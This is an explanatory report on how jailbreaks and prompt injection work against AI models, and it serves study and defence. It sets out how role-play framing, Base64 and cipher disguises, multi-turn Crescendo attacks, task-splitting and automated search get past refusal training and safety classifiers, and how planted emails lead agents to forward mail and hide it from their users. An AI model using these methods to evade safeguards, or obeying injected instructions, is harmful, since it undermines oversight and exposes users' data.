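# Jailbreaking, Prompt Injection and Authorised Red-Teaming of AI Models

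## What are safeguards, jailbreaks, prompt injection and red-teaming?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, and some of what they learn can help people do harm. For example, a model that can repair insecure software can usually attack it too. Companies that offer these models therefore build safeguards, which include every measure they take to stop harmful use, from training the model to closing a customer's account. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that the safeguards should have blocked. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that the people who run or use it never intended. Red-teaming is attacking a system as an adversary would, to find and fix its weaknesses. An onlooker often cannot tell these activities apart, because companies forbid jailbreaking in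 their rules but also pay some people to do it.

### The four parties

Most conversations with a deployed model involve two or three parties, and often another who does not know about the conversation. The provider is the company that trains and runs the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. An operator is a business that builds a product on the provider's model, such as a bank's help desk or a tool for programmers. The operator writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before anything the customer, called the user, types. The remaining party is whoever wrote the outside material that the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it is both provider and operator of ChatGPT.

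A model's users are subject to the provider's usage policy, which sets out what people may do with its models and has legal force through the terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out that breaking the policy breaches the terms, so the company can close the user's account or take legal action. Someone who writes a web page that the model reads has usually not agreed to these terms, and has no authority to give the model instructions.

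### One request, layer by layer

A user might ask a coding assistant to write a working exploit for a file-transfer program that many offices run. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Security staff write exploits to show that a flaw is worth fixing, while criminals write them to break into systems.

The request reaches an input classifier first. A safety classifier is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the main model, that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The classifiers described in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) are versions of Claude, and several can run at once, each looking for one kind of violation. When a classifier flags a request, the provider's system can add instructions to the system prompt that steer the answer away from harm, or it can stop the answer. Anthropic released Claude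 Fable 5 in June 2026 with its strictest safeguards up to that time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier flags a request to this model, the user gets a notice and a less capable model handles the request instead.

If the classifier passes the request, the model has to respond, and its refusal training takes effect. After a model has learned language from a large body of text, developers train it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it tends to decline certain requests. This changes the model's tendencies but can leave the underlying ability in place. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes attackers who try to recover abilities that the later training had curbed.

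If the model writes the exploit anyway, an output classifier can still catch it. This second check has an advantage over the first because working exploit code tends to look like exploit code even when the request was disguised, unless the user has also persuaded the model to disguise the code. Some providers also run monitors that read a model's reasoning, the working text it produces before the answer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts these monitors among the standard safeguards.

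The remaining safeguards work after the conversation and look at accounts more than single messages. Anthropic summarises individual exchanges and then analyses the summaries account by account, because some misuse only shows in aggregate, such as when a user asks for the parts of an exploit over a week but never for the whole. For Fable 5, the company also began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that its staff could study jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* concedes that this change had real drawbacks with customers. The last safeguard is a warning or, in severe cases, termination of the account. NIST suggests that identity checks can make this more effective, presumably because a banned user can otherwise sign up again under another name.

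Providers call this arrangement defence in depth. No single layer has to be perfect, provided the layers fail on different inputs. That condition may not hold. NIST warns that a classifier may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors, and this seems plausible when both come from the same family of models, as Anthropic's do.

When a request fails, the user may be unable to tell whether a classifier blocked it, the model declined it or the product's interface cut the answer short. Longpre and colleagues list this among the difficulties of testing closed systems.

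The layers also depend on the provider running the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without going through a provider's classifiers or needing an account. The effects of refusal training remain in the weights, but further training can remove them.

### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and the target is the provider's safeguards. The user wants something the provider has decided not to supply, such as an exploit, and the person who may get hurt is outside the conversation.

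The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, Willison (2025) reserves the term for attacks on applications that combine the developer's trusted text with untrusted text from elsewhere. The model receives both in one stream and cannot reliably tell instructions from material it should only process.

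In direct prompt injection, the user types the untrusted text, and the target is the operator's system prompt. Willison's mildest example is a user persuading a translation app to talk like a pirate. In indirect prompt injection, a third party writes the text into something the model reads. Willison imagines a stranger emailing instructions to an assistant that has access to someone's mailbox, telling it to find the latest sales figures and forward them to the stranger's address. The mailbox's owner may only have asked for a summary of the day's email. NIST notes that the primary user is often the victim of such an attack.

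Prompt injection can even happen without an attacker. The manual for one of Willison's programs contained a sample prompt that told a model to play a witty gerbil. Somebody built a demonstration chatbot that searched the manual for relevant passages. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot answered as a gerbil.

The email case shows why it matters to distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. Whether an order to forward the sales figures is an attack depends on who gave it, since the owner of the mailbox could innocently give the same order. A detector that has learned to recognise jailbreaks by their requests for dangerous things may well let the order through. Willison warned buyers of security products about this in 2024.

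People use the terms interchangeably anyway, and Willison suspected even then that it was too late to stop them. The confusion is understandable. A user types a jailbreak and a direct injection into the same box. Many products keep some of their safeguards in the system prompt, so a user who overrides that prompt may have done both at once. Jailbreaking methods can also break defences against injection. Even NIST defines the two separately but then discusses defences against jailbreaks as defences against "direct prompt injection". Providers have little reason to be more precise in their usage policies, since they want to forbid ways around their safeguards whatever they are called.

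Willison also argued that injection was much more serious than jailbreaking. In 2024 he said that a jailbreak usually led to nothing worse than an embarrassing screenshot, and that he had not heard of a real crime that depended on one. His view of jailbreaks is much less convincing now. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A jailbreak that released such skills would be very useful to a criminal. His view of injection has more support. Practitioners ranked it first for the third year running in the August 2026 list of risks from the security foundation OWASP, although recorded cases remain relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

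### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unblock. Anthropic explains the differences using what it calls a safety margin, which consists of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests in this margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones, but not clearly harmful ones. Anthropic put in this group a technique from Amazon researchers that led Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws, which weaker models could also find. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks something clearly harmful, but only in one specific case, so it might yield the file-transfer exploit and nothing else. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful requests with one technique.

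Universal jailbreaks appeal to attackers because they are reusable. A serious attack on a computer network takes several steps, and safeguards may block any of them. Anthropic notes that a broader jailbreak is more likely to work at every step, whereas an attacker with a narrow one may need a new jailbreak for the next step.

The term "universal" is narrower than it sounds, though. In FAR.AI's tests, a technique qualifies if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical or cyber attacks, even if it fails on every request in other domains. Anthropic's definition gives no such threshold, so the two organisations could classify the same technique differently. A universal technique also doesn't necessarily work on other companies' models. NIST has a separate term, "transferable", for attacks that do.

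People can disagree about whether something is a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it by prompting alone, but Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Surprising output alone does not make something a jailbreak. For instance, people sometimes count getting a model to reveal its system prompt as a jailbreak, but Anthropic does not try to prevent this with Claude and publishes its system prompts itself.

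### Red teams, with and without permission

The term "red team" comes from the Cold War. In the early 1960s, American planners had a red team play the Soviet Union against a blue team playing the United States. Some of these planners worked at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that ran simulations for the military. The armed forces later used red teams to test their own defences. In 1984, the US Navy formed a unit named Red Cell, which staged attacks on naval bases, ships and nuclear submarines to see how well their guards responded.

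Computer security adopted both the term and the practice. A red team breaks into an organisation at that organisation's request, often without most of the staff knowing. Members who enter buildings at night often carry a letter of authorisation with the phone numbers of people who can vouch for them if a guard catches them. Permission is part of the definition in the US government's NIST glossary, whose entry for *red team* begins with a group of people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack".

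AI researchers borrowed the term "red-teaming" and extended it from security breaches to almost any bad behaviour in a model, including hate speech and leaks of private data. They also stopped requiring that testers have permission. Longpre and colleagues use the term for outsiders who test publicly released models, with or without the company's explicit consent. Sometimes the term refers only to a technique. NIST, for example, describes automated red-teaming in which one model writes attacks on a second and a third judges the results, with no need for a human to refine the attempts.

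The looser usage has some merit. Outside researchers have found real weaknesses in released models, including a tendency for safeguards to fail in less widely spoken languages, and it would be odd not to call them red-teamers just because they had no contract. But the older meaning implied that someone had given permission. Under the looser one, a person who says "I was red-teaming" has described only a method and perhaps a motive.

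### One prompt, three senders

Three people might send the coding assistant exactly the same prompt, a jailbreak designed to make it write the file-transfer exploit. The first wants to steal a company's files with the exploit. The second has read about jailbreaks, wants to see whether this one works, and will close the window once the answer appears. The third works for a firm that the provider has hired to attack its safeguards, and will report the result.

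The input classifier receives the same text in all three cases, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts. The tester might add a sentence explaining the job, but the thief can type the same sentence. For exploit writing and similar work, Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful cases lies in context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" It expected to block such requests on Fable 5 until it had better ways to restrict access to people it knew to be trustworthy. A professional tester using an ordinary account could therefore expect to be refused, just as the thief would be.

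Grouping the curious user, the tester and the thief by intention gives a different result from grouping them by permission. The curious user means no harm, like the tester, but has no permission, like the thief. The tester has permission but could still be careless with the exploit or, conceivably, dishonest. This leaves open whether a provider should go by intention or permission, and how it could determine either from a prompt and an account name.

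## What weaknesses do the main classes of jailbreak exploit?

A jailbreak works only if it exploits a weakness in the coding assistant's safeguards, whether the sender is a thief, a tester or a curious user. There are far fewer of these weaknesses than there are jailbreaks, so researchers tend to classify attacks by the weakness they exploit more than by their wording.

### Two causes proposed in 2023

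The most influential attempt to explain why jailbreaks work is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which traced the attacks to two flaws in how companies trained their models.

Wei and colleagues called one weakness that jailbreaks exploit "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm. Most requests let the model do all three, but a jailbreak can make these goals conflict, for instance by telling the model to begin its answer with an eager agreement. That instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalises models for ignoring harmless instructions. Text that begins with such an agreement very rarely continues with a refusal, so the model tends to carry on. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreement with a plain greeting, the share of harmful requests that GPT-4 answered fell from 22% to 6%.

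The conflict comes from the training objective. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 was based. Simplified, its developers trained it to maximise this score:

score = rating of the answer − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text)

The rating imitates human judges, and the developers choose the weights β and γ. The last two terms preserve the model's language ability during this training, but they also penalise any answer that would be unlikely text, and in some contexts a refusal is very unlikely. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, because more data and computing power do not change the objective.

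The other flaw is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from a huge and varied body of text, but its safety training uses fewer and more ordinary examples, so it can have abilities without having learned when to refuse to use them. The standard example is Base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, used for things like email attachments. GPT-4 had learned Base64 from its original training text and could follow requests written in it, but its safety training probably contained no refusals of such requests. It answered 3% of the harmful requests in plain English, and 34% when both the request and the answer were in Base64.

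Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. For every request, at least one method worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. This is good evidence that the two ideas help people invent jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that they identify the real causes, because the companies kept their training data private and the researchers could only confirm their explanation indirectly. The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), still sorts hand-written jailbreaks under the same two headings. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the explanation a prominent hypothesis but adds that the specific reasons for failure "remain insufficiently understood".

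### False framing and role-play

The most familiar jailbreaks put a harmful request inside a harmless-looking one. The user might ask for a scene in a novel or a missing page of a manual, or ask the model to play a character with no rules. Some users lie about who they are. These attacks mostly exploit competing objectives, because staying in character is a way of following instructions, and the model was originally trained to complete documents.

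Jailbreaks also exploit the fact that the model has only the user's word for why they are asking. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking of models, gives the example of someone who asks how to get a gun to shoot at a crowd. Without the stated purpose, many people ask this question lawfully.

Framing takes little technical skill. Adam Gleave, chief executive of FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that many of the most effective techniques "aren't technical at all", which surprised him as a machine-learning researcher.

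Refusal training can work well against a particular frame. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, including one that succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4. However, it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play, which would have frustrated people using it to write fiction. Timm and colleagues recommend training models to rank instructions by their source, so that users cannot override the provider's rules. They also find that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering, perhaps because they have more opportunity to recognise the frame as a trick.

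OpenAI now trains its models to respond to harmful requests with "safe completions", which give an answer but leave out the dangerous part. Someone who asks how to build explosives might get a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture, according to The Cognitive Revolution. This should weaken attacks based on competing objectives, because the model no longer has to choose between helping and refusing. It also makes jailbreaks harder to count. Researchers used to score an attack as a success if the answer opened agreeably, but an agreeable opening is now weak evidence that the attack worked.

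Role-play works mainly against the model, since an output classifier can still recognise a working exploit when a fictional hacker presents it. Such framing is more effective when the answer could be innocent, because the classifier then also has to infer its purpose.

### Disguising the request

An attacker can also change the form of a request without changing its meaning. Common disguises include ciphers, deliberate misspellings, synonyms for sensitive words, less common languages and pictures of text. These exploit mismatched generalisation, and work only if the model understands the disguised request but the safeguards miss it.

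Better models can widen that range. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, mostly couldn't understand the Base64 requests, which protected it. Wei and colleagues therefore expected more disguises to become possible as models improved. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a small classifier that can't read Base64 will let through a request that the large model behind it reads easily.

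A model that has to decode a cipher while it works out an answer tends to give worse answers. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax, and for a while it offered some reassurance. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, measured the tax on multiple-choice science questions using 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger one, lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. Opus-class models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. The tax was larger on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning, and an early experiment in which the model acted as an agent found a loss of about 40%. The tax may therefore still hinder some attackers, but Zhu and colleagues advise companies not to count on it.

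Disguise can defeat both the model's refusal training and the classifiers. To get past an output classifier, it has to cover the answer as well as the request. In the 2023 tests on GPT-4, encoding both worked on 34% of attempts, compared with 9% for encoding only the request and 6% for encoding only the answer. Those tests did not consider a separate classifier. Wei and colleagues suggest that the start of the model's answer affects whether it goes on to refuse, so an encoded answer makes a refusal less likely.

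Providers can train their classifiers to recognise common encodings, but there will always be others. Timm and colleagues describe two safeguards that get closer to parity. One monitors the model's reasoning, which may show what the model is doing even when its final answer is encoded. The other monitors the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. An activation monitor can use the large model's understanding of a request, so it doesn't need to be able to decode the request itself.

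### Many turns and long contexts

The attacks described so far each fit into one message, but others develop over a conversation. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack called Crescendo, in which the user sends a series of messages that each seem harmless, adapting them to the model's replies, until the model produces something it would have refused at the start. The attack exploits the model's tendency to follow the pattern of the conversation, including its own earlier answers. A safeguard that checks only the newest message can miss the attack because each message goes only slightly further than the last.

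A related method is to invent the earlier conversation. Businesses that use a model through its programming interface can often supply the conversation history, and an attacker can fill it with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Models are very good at continuing a pattern in a prompt. Providers can't simply train this ability away, because it is useful when, for example, a customer wants ten more product descriptions in the same style. The attack presumably improves as models accept longer prompts, which have room for more examples.

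Long prompts can also help jailbreaks succeed even when they contain no pattern for the model to follow. Wei and colleagues hid harmful requests among many unrelated ones, which worked for 44% of the harmful requests on GPT-4 and 47% on Claude v1.3. Few of their other simple methods worked nearly as well on both models.

To address these weaknesses, Timm and colleagues recommend having classifiers read the whole conversation. This takes more computing power and requires the classifiers to recognise where a long exchange is heading, which is harder than recognising a dangerous sentence.

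Published research has covered multi-turn attacks less than single-message ones. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that publishes benchmarks, proposed a method for testing jailbreaks that covers only single-turn attacks. The 2025 taxonomy *Guarding the Guardrails* draws on 1,364 conversations between groups of participants and a model. The participants broke the model's safeguards in 185 of them. But the average conversation had fewer than three messages, counting the model's replies, so most of these attackers can't have tried anything very gradual.

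### Splitting a task into innocent parts

A user who wants the file-transfer exploit could ask how the program checks passwords, then how a certain kind of memory error arises, and then for help with a short piece of buggy code. A student might make any of these requests. The harm comes from combining the answers, which the user does outside the conversation.

Whether this counts as a jailbreak is debatable, because each answer the model gave was acceptable by itself. The weakness is that most safeguards judge only a single request or, at most, a single conversation. Stricter refusals would help only by also denying those answers to the student.

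Monitoring by account is the appropriate safeguard against splitting a task into separate questions, but it doesn't cover questions that the same person sends from another account or to another company's model. The attacker has to know the task's parts and how to put them together, so an expert could do this more easily than a beginner, though the expert also needs less help.

Few public tests measure this class. FAR.AI's tests barely measure it, by design. Timm and colleagues chose requests that would be hard to present as innocent, such as detailed questions about making a resistant bacterium more dangerous, and rejected those that became harmless when a phrase was removed. This was sensible for a test of jailbreaks because it made successes easy to recognise, but a model with a perfect score could still help someone who asks for the parts separately.

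### Automated search

Framing and disguise rely on a person's idea of what might work. Automated search instead uses a program that tries many inputs and keeps those that bring the target model closer to complying. It exploits the fact that a model produces some output for every possible string of text, but its developers can check only a tiny fraction of them. Some of the unchecked strings happen to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

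An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would most raise the probability of a particular output. Vassilev and colleagues note that this output is often an opening that agrees to the request, so the search may be exploiting competing objectives by trying more prompts than a person would. The successful string can look like gibberish. Without the weights, an attacker's program has to send many queries and learn from the replies, or use one model to write attempts and another to judge them.

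Several defences exploit the oddness of these inputs. A filter can measure perplexity, roughly how surprising a text is to a language model, and block text that scores too high. The provider can also reword each prompt, or combine the answers to several slightly altered copies, since a string that depends on its exact characters may not survive the change. These defences use extra computing power and can make ordinary answers worse. Attackers can respond to the perplexity filter by searching only for strings that read naturally. Providers can also make the search harder by limiting the number of queries and withholding the probabilities behind each answer. A long search should also stand out in an account's history, since most of its attempts fail.

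Search can target classifiers as well as models, and its most impressive results have been against classifiers. Zhu and colleagues ran an automated method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, against the classifiers that protected Anthropic's models. A single run found 135 pieces of text that could get a harmful question past the classifier when placed before it. Depending on the model, between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got through. The questions stayed in plain language, so the model had nothing to decode and its answers were nearly as accurate as usual.

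### Attacks that must defeat the model and the classifiers

Each class of jailbreak has at least a partial defence, so attackers combine classes. Wei and colleagues took three simple methods that had each worked on between 22% and 34% of requests with GPT-4. Combined, they worked on 56%, and a version with more additions worked on 94%. Timm and colleagues also test combined attacks, which start from a core strategy that carries the harmful request, such as a story, and can add a persona, a disguise and a follow-up message.

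Combining techniques matters more now than in 2023 because attackers have more layers of defence to get through. An attacker might use a frame to weaken the model's tendency to refuse and a disguise to hide the exchange from the classifiers. But each added technique makes the prompt harder for the model to follow. FAR.AI used at most one disguise at a time because models often couldn't parse prompts with several. In Anthropic's tests, accuracy tended to fall more with jailbreaks that added more length (rank correlation 0.69).

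The same tests show that few jailbreaks both evade a classifier and preserve the model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology questions and ran the exchanges through Anthropic's current classifier. Most jailbreaks almost never evaded it. Some elaborate ciphers did on 52% to 92% of questions, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. A prompt injection against the classifier succeeded on 84% of questions for two of the three models tested, with a 10% to 14% loss of accuracy. Such injections can work because the classifier is also a language model and can treat the text it should classify as instructions. Only the automated search combined high evasion with almost no loss of accuracy. Twenty-five questions on one subject is a small sample, though the gap between the search and everything else was wide.

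Role-play without disguise therefore works mainly against models with weak classifiers or none. Split tasks bypass both layers.

### What the official lists include

NIST, OWASP and FAR.AI have each published a list that people cite as a guide to these attacks. The lists differ because they are written for different readers.

NIST's taxonomy comes closest to explaining why jailbreaks work. Vassilev and colleagues divide the techniques into optimisation, manual methods and automated red-teaming by models. They then divide the manual methods by Wei's two causes. They use "payload splitting" to mean disguising a sensitive word by breaking it up so that a filter misses it, rather than splitting a task. They give Crescendo a short paragraph under automated red-teaming, although people first carried it out by hand.

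OWASP (2026) published its current Top 10 for LLM Applications on August 3, with a mapping to NIST's work. The list ranks risks to businesses that build products on models and has no separate entry for jailbreaking. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide by a company that sells testing tools, explains that OWASP treats jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection in which the attacker tries to make the model break its safety rules. The new edition adds instructions hidden in images and sound, but it doesn't explain why safety training fails. This omission makes some sense, because a business that rents a model can't retrain it and has more use for advice on limiting what the model can do after an attack succeeds.

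FAR.AI's list is the most practical and the least explanatory. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. The list has 23 core strategies, 21 additions that strengthen them, 17 ways of transforming text or converting it to another medium, and 6 follow-up messages. They withheld details of the successful jailbreaks from the public version, so readers can't tell which techniques work best.

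| Class | NIST's taxonomy | FAR.AI's list |
|---|---|---|
| False framing and role-play | Included, under competing objectives | Included, among the core strategies and additions |
| Disguise | Included, under mismatched generalisation | Included, with images of text |
| Many turns | One adaptive attack | Fixed follow-ups that ignore what the model replied |
| Split tasks | No class | No class |
| Automated search | A major class | Excluded for now |
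| Combinations | No class | The basis of the whole test |

The most important gap in the table is automated search, which FAR.AI excluded. Timm and colleagues say that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. They left them out because running a separate search for every model and type of request would have cost too much. A model that passes their test has withstood easily obtained attacks, but a determined attacker may have others.

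### Why fixing a technique leaves its class intact

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. However, researchers keep finding more. The quickest fix is to train the model or a classifier on the offending prompt and similar ones. This blocks the prompt but leaves the weakness it exploited, so someone can still exploit it by expressing the same idea differently.

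FAR.AI's researchers expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts, so they took only the underlying mechanism from each and wrote a new version. Their 67 techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. No company can train against each one, and FAR.AI tried only 1,500.

Even a broader fix may protect against only one class of jailbreak. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play, and role-play stopped working, but every one of the 32 harmful requests still got through by some other method. A fix can also be limited to one subject. Ten of FAR.AI's expert-written attacks unblocked most of its biological requests on Grok 4.3, but none did so on the next version, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, which included chemical and cyber attacks, the newer model had at least as many working jailbreaks as the old one. Protection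 for biology seems to have improved while the general weaknesses remained. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that FAR.AI published, reports a similar unevenness across subjects. It credits most improvements to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers, and only a small part to more capable models.

Some providers have done better. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with any of its 1,500 combinations, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that every weakness found in other models belongs to a class with a known defence. Wei and colleagues were therefore right that bigger models would not solve the problem, but safeguards outside the model have worked better than their paper might have led a reader to expect. An output classifier blocks many variants at once, though an attacker can still disguise the answer or search for a way past it.

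### Why some attacks carry over to other models

When an attack works on more than one model, the most likely reason is that the models share the weakness. Companies train their models on similar text, with similar methods and goals, and in almost any chatbot that follows instructions, an instruction can conflict with a safety rule. A framing that exploits this conflict does not depend on anything specific to one model.

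Jailbreaks can transfer from one model to another. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker can use a model with public weights to find a string that makes it comply, then try that string on a model whose weights are secret. Keeping weights private therefore protects less against automated search than one might expect. The method is less useful against a provider's classifiers, because the attacker has no copy of them to practise on.

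Many attacks don't transfer between models. A role-play attack that worked well on GPT-4 failed completely on Claude v1.3 because Anthropic had trained the model against it. Base64 failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the model couldn't understand the encoding. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models FAR.AI managed to jailbreak, it found that some techniques raised the success rate on both models in every subject, while others raised it in some cases and had little effect or even lowered it in others.

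The safeguards around a model can matter more here than the model itself. Texts from Anthropic's automated search got harmful questions through on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. This may reflect the safeguards rather than a flaw shared by the models, because the researchers had optimised the texts against the classifiers and scored all three models' exchanges with the same one. If a provider uses one classifier for several models, a single attack can expose them all, though improving that classifier can also protect them all.

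## How does prompt injection work, and whom does it harm?

Prompt injection works because a model receives commands and all other text through the same channel, whereas most jailbreaks exploit gaps in what a model has learned to refuse. An assistant's prompt may contain an operator's rules, a user's request and forty emails, and all of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence.

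### Instructions and data in one stream

Developers use markers to show where the system prompt ends and the user's turn begins, and an operator can put more markers around an email to show that it is only material to read. However, the model has merely learned from examples to treat text differently depending on the marker before it, and an attacker can imitate a marker. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran 2,679 successful injections on 15 models. Injections that imitated markers or invented earlier messages were among the most successful kinds, and worked about 30% of the time.

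Willison's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection explains the cause well. A website that pastes a visitor's name into a database command mixes its own instructions with a stranger's text, and a program that pastes an email into a prompt does the same.

Prompt injection differs from SQL injection in how it can be repaired. Web developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The command's meaning is already fixed, so the database can only treat the text as a value. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A database handles instructions and data differently, and a repair can enforce that difference.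 A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token.

Another difference is that a database never needs to obey the name field, but people often want an assistant to act on what it reads. If a colleague emails to ask for a later meeting, the user may be glad when the assistant moves it. An assistant that ignored every emailed request would be safe from injection but not very useful, so assistants have to judge which requests the user would endorse.

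David C therefore prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a program is a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges gets it to misuse its own. Engineers can usually fix this problem in an ordinary program, but on this view they can only make it rarer in a language model and limit the damage. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, a researcher with OWASP, similarly called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June 2026.

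### A stranger's email, step by step

Suppose an assistant can read a user's mailbox and send messages from it, and the user asks it to summarise the morning's email. The assistant calls a search tool, which returns eleven messages, and the program running the assistant adds them to the prompt. Ten are ordinary, but the eleventh, from a stranger, is made to look like an advertisement and includes a request for any assistant reading it to send recent messages to an outside address.

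The prompt now contains two requests, one from the owner and one from the stranger. If the attack works, the model produces a command to forward the messages, and the program carries it out. The mail server sends them because the program is logged in as the owner. The stranger hasn't had to steal a password or break into a server. The assistant then writes its summary, which may not mention that the messages were forwarded.

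The attacker in this example never touches the provider's product and needn't know who owns the mailbox. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. The attack deceives the owner, who sees a plausible summary and has no reason to look further. It also uses the owner's access to the mailbox and the trust that colleagues place in the owner's name. The owner loses privacy, and so do the people who wrote the forwarded messages, some of whom may never have used an AI assistant.

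Other injections do harm without leaking anything. In a scenario designed by Dziemian and colleagues, the stranger's email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the mailbox's owner misses the deadline. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV so that a recruiter's screening model will approve the CV. The recruiter gets an unfair ranking, and a better applicant may lose an interview.

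Products often keep a log of what an assistant has done, so in principle the owner could find out. Dziemian and colleagues think these logs are too long and complicated for people to check in practice, so they treated concealment as part of a successful attack.

### When the user is the attacker

In direct injection, the person typing is the attacker and the operator is usually the intended victim. A customer might try to get a shop's assistant to ignore its system prompt and grant a discount.

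| | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The user | A third party |
| Whose wishes it overrides | The operator's | The user's, and often the operator's |
| Whose access it borrows | What the operator gave the assistant | What the user gave the assistant |
| Who is likely to lose | The operator, sometimes other customers | The user, and people whose data the user holds |
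| Whether the attacker accepted the usage policy | Yes | Usually not |

A direct attacker can see each reply and try again at once, which is a practical advantage. Someone who plants text in a web page usually has to guess what the assistant will be doing when it reads the page and which tools it will have. However, a provider can close a direct attacker's account, while someone who attacks through a web page may not have one.

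What a direct attacker gains depends on what the operator has connected to the model. If a help desk assistant can read only public pages and the customer's own orders, a customer who takes complete control of it gains very little. The same attack on an assistant that can issue refunds may be expensive for the operator.

### A vending machine and other products

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attack on an AI agent that managed a vending machine, produced by Andon Labs, in OpenAI's office. OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model that it trained to find prompt injections and keeps for internal use. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see how the agent responded. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals: the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for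 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

Fifty cents was the lowest price the system allowed, so that limit apparently held even though the model's judgement failed. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and when it published its account in July 2026, new safeguards, which it didn't describe, were still being tested. Some repairs would be fairly simple. For example, ordinary code could refuse to cancel an order unless the request came from the customer who placed it, whatever text the model had read.

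Researchers found similar flaws in other products that summer. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could make a coding agent fetch sensitive data with a developer's permissions, which may cover many projects that the attacker can't see. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

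Criminals were developing indirect injection tools aimed at AI agents by August, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Few cases have been recorded, perhaps partly because a well-concealed attack leaves its victim with nothing to report.

### Whose consent a test needs

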